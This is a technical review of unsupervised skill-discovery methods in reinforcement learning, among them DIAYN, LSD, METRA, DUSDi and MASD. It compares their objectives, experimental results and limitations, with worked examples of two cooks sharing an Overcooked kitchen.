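The first term rewards displacement in the direction of z. The second penalises long displacements, so Park and colleagues removed it. On its own, though, the first term has an easy loophole: φ could multiply all its outputs by a million while the robot stood still. They closed it with a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast a function can change:

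‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

Two states can now be no further apart in φ than they are in the original state space, so the robot has to change its state more to get more reward.

The total displacement is the sum of the displacements at each step, which gives the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz,

where s′ is the next state. Suppose z has length 1. A posture that changes the state by 0.5 can earn at most 0.5 in total, however long the ant holds it, while a walk that changes the state by 20 can earn up to 20. Under DIAYN, by contrast, a recognisable posture keeps earning reward at every step.

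On the ant, φ depended mainly on the x and y coordinates and hardly at all on the joint angles. The legs swing back and forth during a walk, so the joint angles show little lasting change. Coverage fell sharply when Park and colleagues removed any part of the reward, and adding the Lipschitz constraint to DIAYN did not produce large movements. This supports their explanation, because the constraint helps only when the reward also favours larger displacements.

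LSD can also learn discrete skills, but their codes must average to zero. Otherwise, every skill could earn reward by travelling to the same distant state. With 16 discrete skills, the ant learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

The straight-line distance in LSD counts a unit of change in every variable equally, so the choice of units matters. Park and colleagues rescaled each variable according to how much it varied under a random policy. Even the rescaled distance is a poor guide when some changes are much harder to produce than others. In the 2023 experiments, LSD and DIAYN controlled a robot arm with an object on the table in front of it. Both learned to move the arm in many ways but ignored the object.

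The 2023 method, controllability-aware skill discovery, learns its distance during training. A network predicts the next state and how much it usually varies, which gives a probability q(s′|s). The distance from s to s′ grows with −ln q(s′|s), so a transition that the current skills rarely produce counts as long. As the agent masters a transition, its distance shrinks, and harder transitions become more rewarding. In a simulated kitchen, the robot learned to slide open a cabinet, then lift a kettle, and later open a microwave.

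METRA instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This also works when the state is a camera image, where the straight-line distance between pixel values may mean little. Park and colleagues derive METRA by replacing the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance. KL compares only probabilities, while the Wasserstein distance also measures how far one distribution must move to match the other. After some simplifications, the result is LSD's reward with a different constraint. METRA was the first method of its kind to learn varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from images alone.

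| Method | Limit on the distance between two states in φ | What can earn a large reward |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | Their straight-line distance | A large change in the state variables |
| Controllability-aware discovery | A learned distance that grows as the transition becomes less likely | A transition that the current skills rarely produce |
| METRA | 1 if the states are one step apart | A state that takes many steps to reach |

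### Far is not the same as useful

The simulated kitchen tests this directly because it has 13 recognisable tasks, such as turning on a light or opening a door. In the 2023 study, each method learned 16 skills without being given the tasks. The researchers then ran 50 episodes and counted the tasks completed at least once. Controllability-aware discovery completed 10 on average, DIAYN 4 and LSD 2. LSD had travelled much further than DIAYN on the ant, but it did worse here because moving the arm a long way does not by itself complete a task such as opening a microwave. The learned distance helped because the useful actions in this kitchen were also the difficult ones, which will not be true everywhere.

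Even skills that cover a lot of ground can fail when the starting point changes. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained METRA's humanoid from the same starting position every time. A manager then used its skills to reach random goals. It succeeded in 52% of attempts from the usual start but 4% from random ones. For a four-legged robot, success fell from 81% to 4%. The policy had learned to use the robot's absolute coordinates, so the same skill produced different movements in different places.

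Their method, GenDa, keeps METRA's distance but gives the policy a summary of the state that leaves out most of what φ already represents, such as location. From random starts, it succeeded in 68% of attempts with the humanoid and 35% with the four-legged robot. Without the summary, the four-legged robot still covered a large area in training but struggled from random starts, a weakness the coverage score did not reveal. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that rewarding temporal distance encourages large movements and makes fine manipulation harder to learn.

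The reward has another limitation for repetitive tasks. Ignoring discounting, its sum over an episode is (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz, so any sequence that ends in the state where it began earns zero. This fits METRA's weak result on heading in the experiments by Cathomen and colleagues. In Overcooked, if the state does not include the score or the time, LSD and METRA would give no net reward to a cook that makes a soup, delivers it and returns to its starting tile with the kitchen as it was. They would also give zero for a full lap of Coordination Ring in either direction, although the direction can matter a great deal to the other cook.

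Research in 2026 has largely accepted the criticism of DIAYN. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that discriminator-based objectives can saturate once a classifier separates the skills perfectly, and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes distance as the usual way to get broader coverage. Both also discuss methods that use outside knowledge about which behaviours are worth learning, such as language that makes skills differ in meaning or examples of desirable transitions. SCALAR uses a language model to propose the skills, while *COLLIE* describes methods that guide exploration with human preferences. These methods may find more useful skills, but they give up some of DIAYN's original advantage, that nobody had to specify in advance what would be useful.

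## Telling the learner which state variables count

DIAYN's centre-of-mass prior limited the discriminator's input, but it didn't limit what else the ant changed as it moved. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) limit those other changes by dividing the state into separate variables, choosing which ones each skill should change, and penalising the skill for changing the others.

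This requires a factored state, which is a list of N variables:

s = (s¹, s², …, sᴺ).

In Overcooked, one variable could be the cook's position, another the item in its hands and a third the number of onions in the pot. Each skill has a set of target variables, V, which must leave out at least one variable. A change to any variable outside V is a side effect. Colaço Carr and colleagues measure side effects as the expected number of non-target variables that differ between the start of the skill (s₀) and its end (s_T):

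E[Σ_{j∉V} 1{s_Tʲ ≠ s₀ʲ}],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a skill's only target is the item the cook holds. If the cook fetches an onion and stops beside the onion stack, its position has changed, which counts as one side effect. If it carries the onion back to its starting tile, there are none. Many of the trained skills did the equivalent, collecting an object and then returning to where they began.

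### The focused reward

Focused DIAYN gives each target variable its own discriminator, qᵢ, which sees only that variable. The reward at each step is

r = Σ_{i∈V} [ln qᵢ(z|sₜⁱ) − ln p(z)] − ℓ(s₀, sₜ).

The penalty ℓ is zero when every non-target variable has its starting value, and positive otherwise. In the experiments it was a weighted distance, scaled so that the largest possible change in any one variable incurred a penalty of 10. With 16 equally likely skills and one target each, the information part of the reward cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77 nats, so the penalty for changing a non-target variable may be much larger than the reward for making a skill recognizable.

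Colaço Carr and colleagues also applied this approach to VIC and to LSD, the distance-based method, by calculating each method's usual reward from the target variables alone and subtracting ℓ.

### Tools, plants and mud

They tested all three versions in small grid worlds where the agent moves one cell at a time and slips in a wrong direction one time in ten.

| Environment | State variables | Task given after skill learning |
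|---|---|---|
| FourRooms | Position; whether the agent has each of four tools | Collect all four tools and reach the far corner |
| ForageWorld | Position; amounts of two resources; whether each of three plants is destroyed | Collect two units of each resource without destroying a plant |
| MudWorld | Position; whether the agent is muddy; whether it has the treasure; number of muddy cells | Collect the treasure while tracking mud onto fewer than five cells |

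Each method learned 16 skills. In the focused versions, two skills targeted each tool, resource or treasure, and the rest targeted position.

To measure exploration in FourRooms, the researchers ran every possible sequence of skills of a given length and counted the distinct states where the sequences ended. They plotted the fraction of all states reached against sequence length and took the area under the curve. Focusing raised this area from 0.62 to 1.69 for DIAYN (2.7 times), from 0.35 to 1.86 for VIC (5.3 times) and from 0.61 to 1.84 for LSD (3 times).

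Most of that gain probably comes from assigning skills to tools rather than from the penalty. Ordinary DIAYN can satisfy its objective by sending all 16 skills to different positions, without picking up a tool. DUSDi, an earlier method with a different penalty, covered about as many states as the focused skills when it received the same assignment.

The penalty mattered more in the later tasks. Agents with ordinary skills failed in all three environments. DUSDi matched the focused skills in FourRooms, where side effects do no harm, but did clearly worse than them in ForageWorld. In MudWorld, only agents with focused skills completed the task, and even they failed when the researchers set the penalty to zero.

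Colaço Carr and colleagues then trained the agents on incomplete rewards, which left out the plants in ForageWorld and the tracked mud in MudWorld. Agents with focused skills still did well on the full task, while the others earned the incomplete reward at the expense of the full one. The focused agents didn't need to learn that plants matter because the skills they chose from already avoided them. Those skills could be a handicap if a later task required clearing the plants. Both environments are also very small, so the program could store a separate value for every state and action, and the researchers have yet to test the method on robots or continuous skills.

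### Two penalties that disagree

DUSDi comes from Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. It splits the skill label into one component for each state variable, z = (z¹, …, zᴺ), and runs all the components at once. In a car, one component could set the speed, another the steering and a third the headlights. The objective is

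Σᵢ [I(Sⁱ;Zⁱ) − λ I(S^¬ⁱ;Zⁱ)],

where S^¬ⁱ means every variable except the i-th. The first term rewards a component for affecting its own variable, and the second penalises it for revealing itself through the others. Hu and colleagues keep λ below 1, and use 0.1, because controlling one object sometimes requires moving another, such as a tool. A stronger penalty could then cancel the reward for controlling the object at all.

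DUSDi penalises the information that other state variables carry about the skill, while focused skill discovery penalises changes in those variables. Colaço Carr and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot arm beside a cup of coffee. Suppose that two equally likely skills move the gripper left or right. The gripper's position always identifies the skill, so both methods start with 0.693 nats of information about it. DUSDi then subtracts 0.1 times the information that the cup's state gives about the skill, and the focused method subtracts 10 if the coffee spills.

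| What happens to the cup | Information in the cup (nats) | DUSDi score | Focused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill knocks it over | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Only the "right" skill knocks it over | 0.693 | 0.624 | −4.307 |
| Both skills knock it over | 0 | 0.693 | −9.307 |

If both skills spill the coffee, an observer can't tell from the cup which skill was used, so DUSDi gives the same score as if neither had touched it. Two spills score higher than one, so an agent whose "right" skill can't avoid the cup could raise its score by making the "left" skill hit it as well. The grid-world results fit this explanation. DUSDi's skills for collecting objects damaged nearby plants in ForageWorld and left the agent muddy in MudWorld, where it can't reach the treasure without stepping in mud.

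Like DIAYN, DUSDi estimates the information with discriminators, which can only underestimate it on average. The penalty is therefore too small whenever a discriminator misses a connection. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this but use the estimate because upper bounds are harder to compute.

DUSDi achieves its aim of letting a manager adjust one thing without disturbing the rest. Hu and colleagues compared it with a version of DIAYN that had the same multi-part labels. On a scale where 1 means each label component affects a single variable, DUSDi scored 0.833 in a simulated household and DIAYN scored 0.017. DIAYN's states still carried a lot of information about its labels, but each component affected many variables at once. DUSDi also did better on tasks that required controlling several things together, though it had little advantage on a two-legged walker that only had to travel. In these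 task comparisons, the researchers removed the robot's readings of its own body from the discriminator's input for every skill-discovery method, which already ruled out skills that differ only in posture.

Cathomen and colleagues extended DUSDi by letting the user choose a different objective for each variable, and they combined METRA for position with DIAYN for heading. *SUSD* (Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) also combines separate skill variables with a distance-based reward. Cathomen and colleagues added a hand-written reward for standing in a stable posture and let the user adjust the weight on each part. The user made many of the important decisions before training began. The posture reward reduced forbidden contacts involving the robot's thighs from 4.04% to 0.03% per step. The skills transferred from simulation to a real four-legged robot, and an operator could combine them,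 for instance to make it walk while tilting its body. In the simulated navigation task, a manager using a hand-tuned walking controller did only slightly better than one using these skills, reaching the goal in 87% of attempts.

### Learning what is relevant

*SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses interactions between objects to identify what is relevant. A household robot can move to thousands of distinguishable positions without cutting a peach with a knife, but many household tasks depend on such interactions. SkiLD trains a model to predict what happens next, then checks whether leaving out one object makes the prediction for another much worse. If leaving out the rag makes the model much worse at predicting that the car becomes clean, SkiLD treats the rag as having affected the car.

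Each SkiLD skill specifies a pattern of interactions, g, and a label, b, for different ways of producing it. The reward is

r = 1{the pattern matches g} × (1 + λ ln q(b|s,g)).

The second part uses DIAYN's reward, but a robot earns it only while producing the required interaction, so recognisable poses alone earn nothing. An upper policy chooses which interaction pattern to practise and earns more for rare ones.

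In a car-washing grid world, Wang and colleagues trained each method for ten million steps and then ran 500 episodes with random skills. SkiLD cleaned the car with the rag in 19% of episodes, while DIAYN and controllability-aware discovery never did. SkiLD also did best on nine of ten later tasks and was the only method to succeed at all on the two hardest, though it was still far from reliable. Without the interaction patterns, it failed completely on the three car-washing tasks used for this comparison. SkiLD depends on the designer to list the objects and on the assumption that unusual interactions between them are worth learning, which would include knocking over a cup of coffee.

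People can make the judgement more directly. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) describes a method called SRSD, in which a person watches short clips of the agent and assigns each to a category, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. SRSD divides the skills equally among the relevant categories and rewards each skill with the log of the probability the network gives to its assigned category. The formula resembles DIAYN's, but a person decides what the categories mean. SRSD adds this reward to CIC's rewards for exploration and diversity, so skills can still vary within a category.

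Relevant behaviour can be rare. When clips were chosen at random, only 15% of labels on the four-legged robot and 2% on the hopper were for relevant categories. SRSD uses its current predictions to choose more promising clips, which raised the share above half on every robot. With 1,400 labels and further training on each task, SRSD was more likely to score higher when compared with any of the other methods. But a program generated those labels from the rewards for the tasks later used as tests, so the labels effectively gave SRSD information about the tests in advance. People provided the labels in only one trial, a simple navigation problem for which the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes.

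*COLLIE* needs fewer labels because it spreads each one to nearby states. It builds on METRA's map, φ, in which states a few steps apart lie close together, and assumes that such states are usually about equally desirable. A labeller marks short segments as bad (0), neutral (1) or good (2). For any new state, COLLIE finds the distance to the nearest example of each kind and calculates a weighted average of the three scores, w(s), in which closer examples count for more. A state equally close to bad and neutral examples, and far from any good one, gets about 0.5. The skill reward becomes

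r = w(s)(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz,

so movement through bad regions earns little.

In one test, an ant had to explore while avoiding the southern part of the floor. The score added one point for each safe square visited and subtracted one for each unsafe square. METRA scored −1,426 because it explored everywhere, and DIAYN scored −4 because it hardly moved. With 40 labelled segments, COLLIE scored 1,333, close to the 1,381 it achieved with a hand-written guide. But COLLIE did not always produce safe skills. On a later task that penalised leaving a permitted area, its best skill scored 674 but its average was −913, compared with 210 for DIAYN's nearly motionless skills. A program labelled the segments using the designers' rules, so these results are better evidence of how far a few consistent judgements generalise than of how well people would provide them.

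### When the variables describe a partner

A designer could apply any of these methods to Overcooked and include the partner's position and held item among the state variables. None of the experiments above tested this. DUSDi's largest environment had ten agents, but a single policy controlled all of them.

If the partner's position is a non-target variable, the change penalty lowers the agent's reward whenever the partner leaves its starting tile, even if the agent didn't cause the move. In Coordination Ring, the agent could reduce this penalty by blocking the partner. DUSDi's penalty would not apply to movements unrelated to the agent's skill, but it would discourage useful influence. For example, if a skill reliably passes an onion to the partner across a counter, what the partner holds gives information about the skill, which DUSDi penalizes when the held item is a non-target variable.

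Using the partner's state variables as targets would reward any kind of influence on the partner. Suppose that, in Forced Coordination, one skill puts onions within the partner's reach and the other puts out plates. If the partner always takes what it finds, the item it holds identifies the skill, and the pair of skills gets the full 0.693 nats. The pair would get the same 0.693 nats if one skill supplied onions and the other supplied nothing, although the second skill would leave the partner with no work to do. Cathomen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they added the position of a 10-kilogram box to their robot's target variables. The robot often learned to move the box by crashing into it.

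A target the agent cannot influence, such as the partner's fixed preference for fetching onions or plates, would produce no skills. The information reward would average zero whatever the agent does, even though the right response depends on that preference.

Human labels could mark helpful behaviour directly, but they would have to take the partner into account. In Counter Circuit, holding out an onion at the central counter helps if the partner comes to collect it, but wastes time if the partner always walks round to the onion stack. COLLIE calculates the weight w(s) from the current state alone, so it gives both cases the same weight if the kitchen looks the same.

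## Two cooks in a small kitchen: DIAYN's objective with a partner present

DIAYN's original objective has no target variables and no human labels, but a partner still affects which skills it rewards. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen, and one of them is learning two skills. The program picks each skill half the time, so a state can reveal at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, about the skill. The discriminator is perfect, meaning it always gives the true probability of each skill.

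Suppose the agent stands in a corner, where it can turn towards either of two counters without moving. It faces one counter under skill 1 and the other under skill 2. The direction always identifies the skill, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum, even though the team is no closer to making a soup.

Now suppose that skill 1 puts an onion on the left end of a shared counter and skill 2 puts it on the right end. The partner gets in the way of half the attempts. Each time this happens, the agent is left holding the onion in the same place, whichever skill it was using. The discriminator is certain of the skill after a successful pass and can only guess after a blocked one. The remaining uncertainty is therefore

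H(Z|S) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.693 = 0.347 nats,

and the mutual information is also 0.347 nats. Passing onions earns half as much as turning on the spot.

The agent can recover the missing 0.347 nats without passing any more onions. If it also faces a different way under each skill, the discriminator can identify the skill even when the partner blocks the pass. The onion then adds no information, and the agent could stop passing onions without losing any reward.

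Finally, suppose that skill 1 means "take the partner's side of the kitchen" and skill 2 means "take the other side", and that the partner is on each side half the time. A discriminator given only the agent's position can't identify the skill better than chance, because an agent on the left is equally likely to be joining a partner on the left or avoiding one on the right. If the discriminator is also given the partner's position, it can identify the skill every time.

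| How the two skills differ | What the discriminator sees | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Facing one counter or the other | The agent's direction | 0.693 |
| Passing an onion left or right, with half the attempts blocked | The onion's position | 0.347 |
| Taking the partner's side or the other side | The agent's position | 0 |
| Taking the partner's side or the other side | Both cooks' positions | 0.693 |

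McGill University's *COMP760, Summary of Lecture 13* gives an abstract version of the last two rows with three random bits, any two of which determine the third. The mutual information between any two of them is zero, but it rises to one bit, or 0.693 nats, given the third.

In Overcooked, the full state includes both cooks, so DIAYN would normally reward the side-taking skills as much as turning on the spot. If a designer gave the discriminator only the agent's own position, DIAYN would miss those skills. The centre-of-mass prior restricted the ant's discriminator in a similar way to discourage useless poses, but in Overcooked the restriction would remove the information needed to recognise the skills.

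DIAYN can miss a skill even with the full state if the skill depends on the partner's habits. Suppose some partners prefer to handle onions and others prefer plates. One skill supplies the item the partner prefers, and another supplies the other item. An onion on the counter doesn't reveal which skill the agent is using unless the same state reveals the partner's preference. DIAYN's discriminator takes one state at a time, so it cannot infer the preference from what the partner did earlier. The standard policy also takes only the current state, so it might not be able to carry out these skills.

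### The general rule

Let W be something about the partner that is already fixed when the skill begins, such as its policy or starting side, and let S be the rest of the state. The chain rule for mutual information divides what S and W together reveal about the skill in two ways:

I(Z;S,W) = I(Z;W) + I(Z;S|W)

I(Z;S,W) = I(Z;S) + I(Z;W|S).

I(Z;S|W) is the information that S gives about the skill to an observer who already knows W. DIAYN draws the skill at random, independently of the partner, so I(Z;W) is zero. Mutual information cannot be negative, so

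I(Z;S,W) = I(Z;S|W) ≥ I(Z;S).

Cover and Chiang's *Duality Between Channel Capacity and Rate Distortion With Two-Sided State Information* uses the same step to analyse a communication channel whose condition varies. The skill corresponds to the message, the discriminator to the receiver and the partner to the channel's condition. A receiver with access to the condition can get at least as much information about the message as one without it.

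W does not include where the partner goes later, because the agent's skill can influence that. Those movements belong in S.

I(Z;S|W) is also an average over partners, so the objective favours skills that remain recognisable with every partner. If two skills are recognisable with only one of 16 equally likely partners, I(Z;S|W) is 0.693/16, or 0.043 nats, even if the skills double the team's score with that partner.

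The difference between the two sides of the inequality is I(Z;W|S), the extra information from seeing the partner. It is zero for the facing skills, whose direction already identifies them, and 0.693 nats for the side-taking skills. A reward based on this difference would therefore distinguish the two pairs.

In *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020) developed a reward of this kind for a single agent, with the agent's starting state in place of the partner. They found that VIC's discriminator tended to make little use of the starting state when the final state was enough to identify the skill, so each skill led to a fixed destination. Their method adds a second predictor that uses only the final state, and the agent's reward is the difference between the probabilities the two predictors give to the correct skill.

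On a simulated two-joint arm, each VIC skill ended in one position wherever the arm began, while each of the new skills turned the joints by a certain amount from any starting position. Baumli and colleagues then gave both sets of skills to a manager on six Atari games. The new skills helped it learn faster on most games, although the results were mixed.

In the kitchen, this reward would remove the incentive to face a particular counter, but the agent could still earn the maximum by turning towards the partner under one skill and away under the other, because its direction would identify the skill only when combined with the partner's position. These skills depend on the partner but don't help to make soup.

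### When a manager chooses the skill

DIAYN draws skills at random during skill learning so that the agent keeps practicing every skill. When a manager instead chooses the skill Z after watching the partner, Z depends on W, and I(Z;W) is no longer zero.

Suppose half the partners walk clockwise round Coordination Ring and half walk anticlockwise. The manager always chooses skill 1 with the first group and skill 2 with the second. The partner's direction then identifies the skill, so I(Z;W) is 0.693 nats. A discriminator that can see the partner would give the full reward even to an agent that stood still under both skills.

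Subtracting I(Z;W) removes this free reward and leaves I(Z;S|W). Cover and Chiang make the same subtraction when the sender knows the condition of the channel and can adapt its signal to it. In the kitchen, however, the subtraction leaves no reward for perfect coordination. Suppose that both skills are exactly right and the agent always walks in the direction that suits its partner. The partner then determines the skill, so the state adds no information about it and I(Z;S|W) is zero. To get a positive reward, the manager would sometimes have to choose the skill that sends the agent the wrong way.

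Both problems can affect any method that rewards recognisable skills while a manager is choosing among them. DIAYN avoids these problems because it trains the manager after it has learned the skills, using only the task reward.

### Does DIAYN ignore partners?

In the paper that introduced PASD, Ahmad and colleagues argue that I(Z;S) is a poor objective for teamwork in general. The states a skill reaches depend on the partner's policy as well as the agent's, but they argue that the agent can raise I(Z;S) to its maximum, H(Z), through minor variations in its own behaviour that reveal little about the partner. They add that discriminators trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are biased towards spurious features. They conclude that the agent learns small, repeatable movements that don't improve coordination.

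Ahmad and colleagues compare two policies with the same partner. One explores more of the environment, but both can reach H(Z), the maximum of DIAYN's objective. They conclude that the objective does not favor policies that coordinate better.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, had made the same comparison for an agent acting alone. They conclude that the objective "discourages" far-reaching skills, but this doesn't follow, because failing to reward travel is not the same as penalising it.

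The version with a partner has the same weakness. The calculation would be identical if the partner left the kitchen. It also compares how widely the policies explore rather than how well they coordinate, and a cook who wanders everywhere may be less helpful than one who stays near the pot. Skills that matter to the partner can also reach the ceiling. In Coordination Ring, walking clockwise under one skill and anticlockwise under the other gives the full 0.693 nats if the partner leaves room. The ceiling therefore shows that the objective neither favors nor penalizes skills that matter to the partner.

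Something else must explain why the agent would choose useless differences over useful ones. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to the bias of cross-entropy, which they describe as well known. They cite Wei, Ye and colleagues (2023). *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning* studies image classifiers that learn new classes from a stream of data seen only once. A classifier that has to separate aeroplanes from cats might learn to separate blue sky from green grass, which stops working once the classifier must also learn birds and deer.

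Wei and colleagues support this with heat maps showing that some classifiers predicted the correct class while focusing on the background. But they say shortcuts are especially serious in this setting because the classifier trains on the data only once. They do not single out cross-entropy, and their own method keeps a cross-entropy term. They also report that a rival method similar to contrastive learning, which PASD uses, only partly reduced the problem.

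Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give better evidence for the claim in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the correct label, so the classifier could have used it alone. Another was ten times larger but matched the label only about 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on new examples in which the larger input matched the label only 10% of the time.

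A large input needs only a small weight to have a large effect. When the training examples can be separated perfectly, gradient descent with cross-entropy moves towards the smallest weights that separate them by a set margin. In this case, the classifier used the larger input for most examples and the random noise to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the shortcut is sufficiently reliable and large, and there are enough noise inputs. They also developed losses that encourage equal margins on all examples, which reduced the use of shortcuts in several image and language tasks.

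*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. The paper found that networks can rely too much on the easier-to-extract feature, even when another predicts better.

These results support the narrower claim that cross-entropy training can, under certain conditions, favour an easy feature over a better one. They don't transfer directly to DIAYN, because a shortcut in an image dataset is wrong for some images, while DIAYN's agent produces its own data and can make its direction match the skill every time, so that a discriminator relying on direction makes no mistakes.

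The usual meaning of "shortcut" doesn't quite fit either. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed formal definition, but that in the existing ones a shortcut is easy to learn and a network that learns only shortcuts cannot solve the underlying task in general. While DIAYN is learning skills, the discriminator's only task is to identify the skill, and it can do that from direction. Direction becomes a shortcut only when someone adds another aim, such as coordinating with a partner.

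A bias towards easy features could still matter early in training. If the agent faces slightly different ways under its two skills, and the discriminator learns to detect this first, the agent earns reward for exaggerating the difference. Whether direction is easier to detect than an onion's position depends partly on how the program represents the kitchen. Ahmad and colleagues do not measure this. One test would be to hide the agent's direction from the discriminator and see whether the agent learns to pass onions or just finds another trivial difference.

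The kitchen example suggests a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on any bias in the discriminator. DIAYN gives a reward at every step, so it favours differences that appear early and persist. In a 400-step game, an agent that faces a different way from the start under each skill earns about 277 nats, ignoring discounting. An agent that instead delivers an onion to a different end of the counter under each skill earns about 270 nats, if delivery takes 10 steps and the onion stays there. If the partner blocks half the attempts and the agent doesn't try again, the average falls to 135.

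Even a helpful partner can reduce the reward. Suppose the partner takes the onion from either end of the counter and puts it in the same pot. The kitchen then no longer shows where the agent left the onion. If we ignore the cooks' positions, the agent earns 6.93 nats when the onion stays on the counter for 10 steps, but only 1.39 when the partner collects it after two. The agent would earn more with a slower partner, so the objective is biased against some kinds of cooperation. The argument from the ceiling does not reveal this bias.

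Ahmad and colleagues also object that maximising I(Z;S) doesn't stop a manager from choosing very different skills in two similar states where the partner behaves in much the same way. That is true, but the task reward that later trains DIAYN's manager can teach it to choose consistently if consistency helps the team. In the IAD paper, they make a more modest version of this criticism, that a manager may treat trivial differences as distinct skills. This version fits DIAYN better, because the skills available to a manager limit how well it can do.

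### DIAYN's defence

Eysenbach and colleagues proposed DIAYN as a way to learn a varied set of skills before the task is known, and they did not say that the skills would coordinate with a partner. They accept that one skill might do something useless, such as act at random, as long as the others are distinguishable from it. On this view, a skill that only faces a counter does no harm if another skill passes onions, because a manager can learn which skill to use with each partner.

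A later proof gives this defence some support. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, ask which starting point would best prepare an agent for an unknown task. The starting point is ρ, the average distribution of states that the skills visit. An opponent then chooses the most difficult reward, and the agent adapts by moving to a new distribution, ρ*, that keeps the following cost as low as possible:

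regret + KL(ρ*‖ρ).

Regret is the reward the agent still loses compared with the best policy, and the KL term is the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Maximising mutual information gives the starting point with the lowest worst-case sum of the two. The opponent can choose any reward that depends on the state, including one for facing a particular counter, so even skills that involve facing different counters count as preparation.

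The same paper proves that the skills do not include the best policy for every task, however many the agent learns, because beyond a certain number new skills duplicate old ones. The proof assumes an idealised form of adaptation and lets the learner choose how often to use each skill, whereas DIAYN uses them all equally often.

A more serious limitation for teamwork is that the proof covers an unknown reward but not an unknown partner. It assumes the environment always responds to the agent's actions in the same way, and a new partner changes that response. An agent that learned to walk clockwise round Coordination Ring with one partner might get stuck behind another and no longer reach the states the skill was meant to reach.

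The defence also requires at least one skill to be useful to the partner, and the agent may have few skills. Ahmad and colleagues used six in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where they used five. Cramped Room has six floor tiles, and a cook can face four ways on each, which gives 24 recognisable combinations before counting any onions or plates. If the partner stays out of the way, six skills can reach the maximum of 1.79 nats with just six of these combinations. A manager with only those skills could not pass an onion, even if it correctly identified what its partner needed.

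## Skills learned jointly by a whole team

DIAYN trains a single agent, even when a partner is present. Another approach gives every member of a team the same skill label and trains them together. *Skill Discovery of Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (He, Shao and Ji, 2020) introduced one such method, Multi-agent Skill Discovery (MASD). If the reward only required the team's skill to be recognisable, one agent could make it recognisable alone while the others ignored the label. MASD therefore rewards skills that an observer can identify from the whole team but not from any one agent.

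### A skill that only the pair reveals

He et al. illustrate this with a one-step game for two agents. Each agent starts with a random bit, 0 or 1, and either keeps it or flips it. The agents have two equally likely skills, and the table shows two ways they could perform them.

| Pattern | Final bits under skill 0 | Final bits under skill 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 01 or 10 | 00 or 11 |
| One-agent | 00 or 01 | 10 or 11 |

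In the matching pattern, the bits differ under skill 0 and match under skill 1. An observer who sees both bits can always identify the skill, which gives the full 0.693 nats. One bit alone gives no information about the skill, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under either skill.

In the one-agent pattern, the first agent's bit equals the skill label and the second agent's bit is random. The mutual information between the label and the joint state is again 0.693 nats, so maximising it doesn't favour either pattern.

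The matching pattern is possible only if at least one agent can see the other's bit. If each agent saw only its own bit, the two final bits would be independent given the skill. The two bits together could then identify the skill with certainty only if one of them could do so by itself.

### The two terms and the training loop

MASD's objective for N agents is

F = I(Z;S¹,…,Sᴺ) − (1/N) Σᵢ I(Z;Sⁱ),

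where Sⁱ is the state of agent i. The first term rewards the team for revealing the skill, and the second penalises what the agents reveal individually, on average. The matching pattern scores 0.693 nats. The one-agent pattern scores 0.347, because the first agent gives the skill away.

For two agents, the chain rule turns the objective into

F = ½ I(Z;S¹|S²) + ½ I(Z;S²|S¹).

This is the average amount that each agent's state adds for an observer who has already seen the other's.

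The program estimates the first term with a global discriminator, which reads every agent's state, and the second with N local discriminators, which read one agent's state each. The training loop resembles DIAYN's, except that every agent gets the same label z and the whole team receives the reward

r = ln q(z|s¹,…,sᴺ) − (β/N) Σᵢ ln qᵢ(z|sⁱ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The agents learn with MADDPG, a standard algorithm in which each agent has its own policy, but the critics see all the observations and actions during training.

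Training is cooperative between the agents and the global discriminator, as in DIAYN. It is adversarial between the agents and the local discriminators, because the agents get more reward when the local discriminators fail. As with DUSDi, a weak discriminator makes the penalty too small. He et al. report that the adversarial part made learning much slower.

### What the experiments found

In the bit game, agents trained without the penalty consistently settled on patterns like the one-agent pattern. With β at 1.5, they reached the matching pattern in all but a few imperfect cases. For this test, He and colleagues replaced the average in the penalty with the smallest of the local terms ln qᵢ. As printed, that formula would give both patterns the same reward, because the second agent does not reveal the skill in either. "Smallest" is probably a misprint for "largest", since the largest term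 is the one that penalises the most revealing agent.

They then tested MASD in a simulated plane where several agents move freely. The program began with a few skills and added more once the global discriminator could recognise the existing ones reliably. With β at 0.5, the agents learned 30 skills, compared with 17 without the penalty. The skills differed in the lengths of the agents' paths and the angles between them, and still did when the researchers shifted the starting positions slightly. He and colleagues do not report how much the number of skills varied between training runs.

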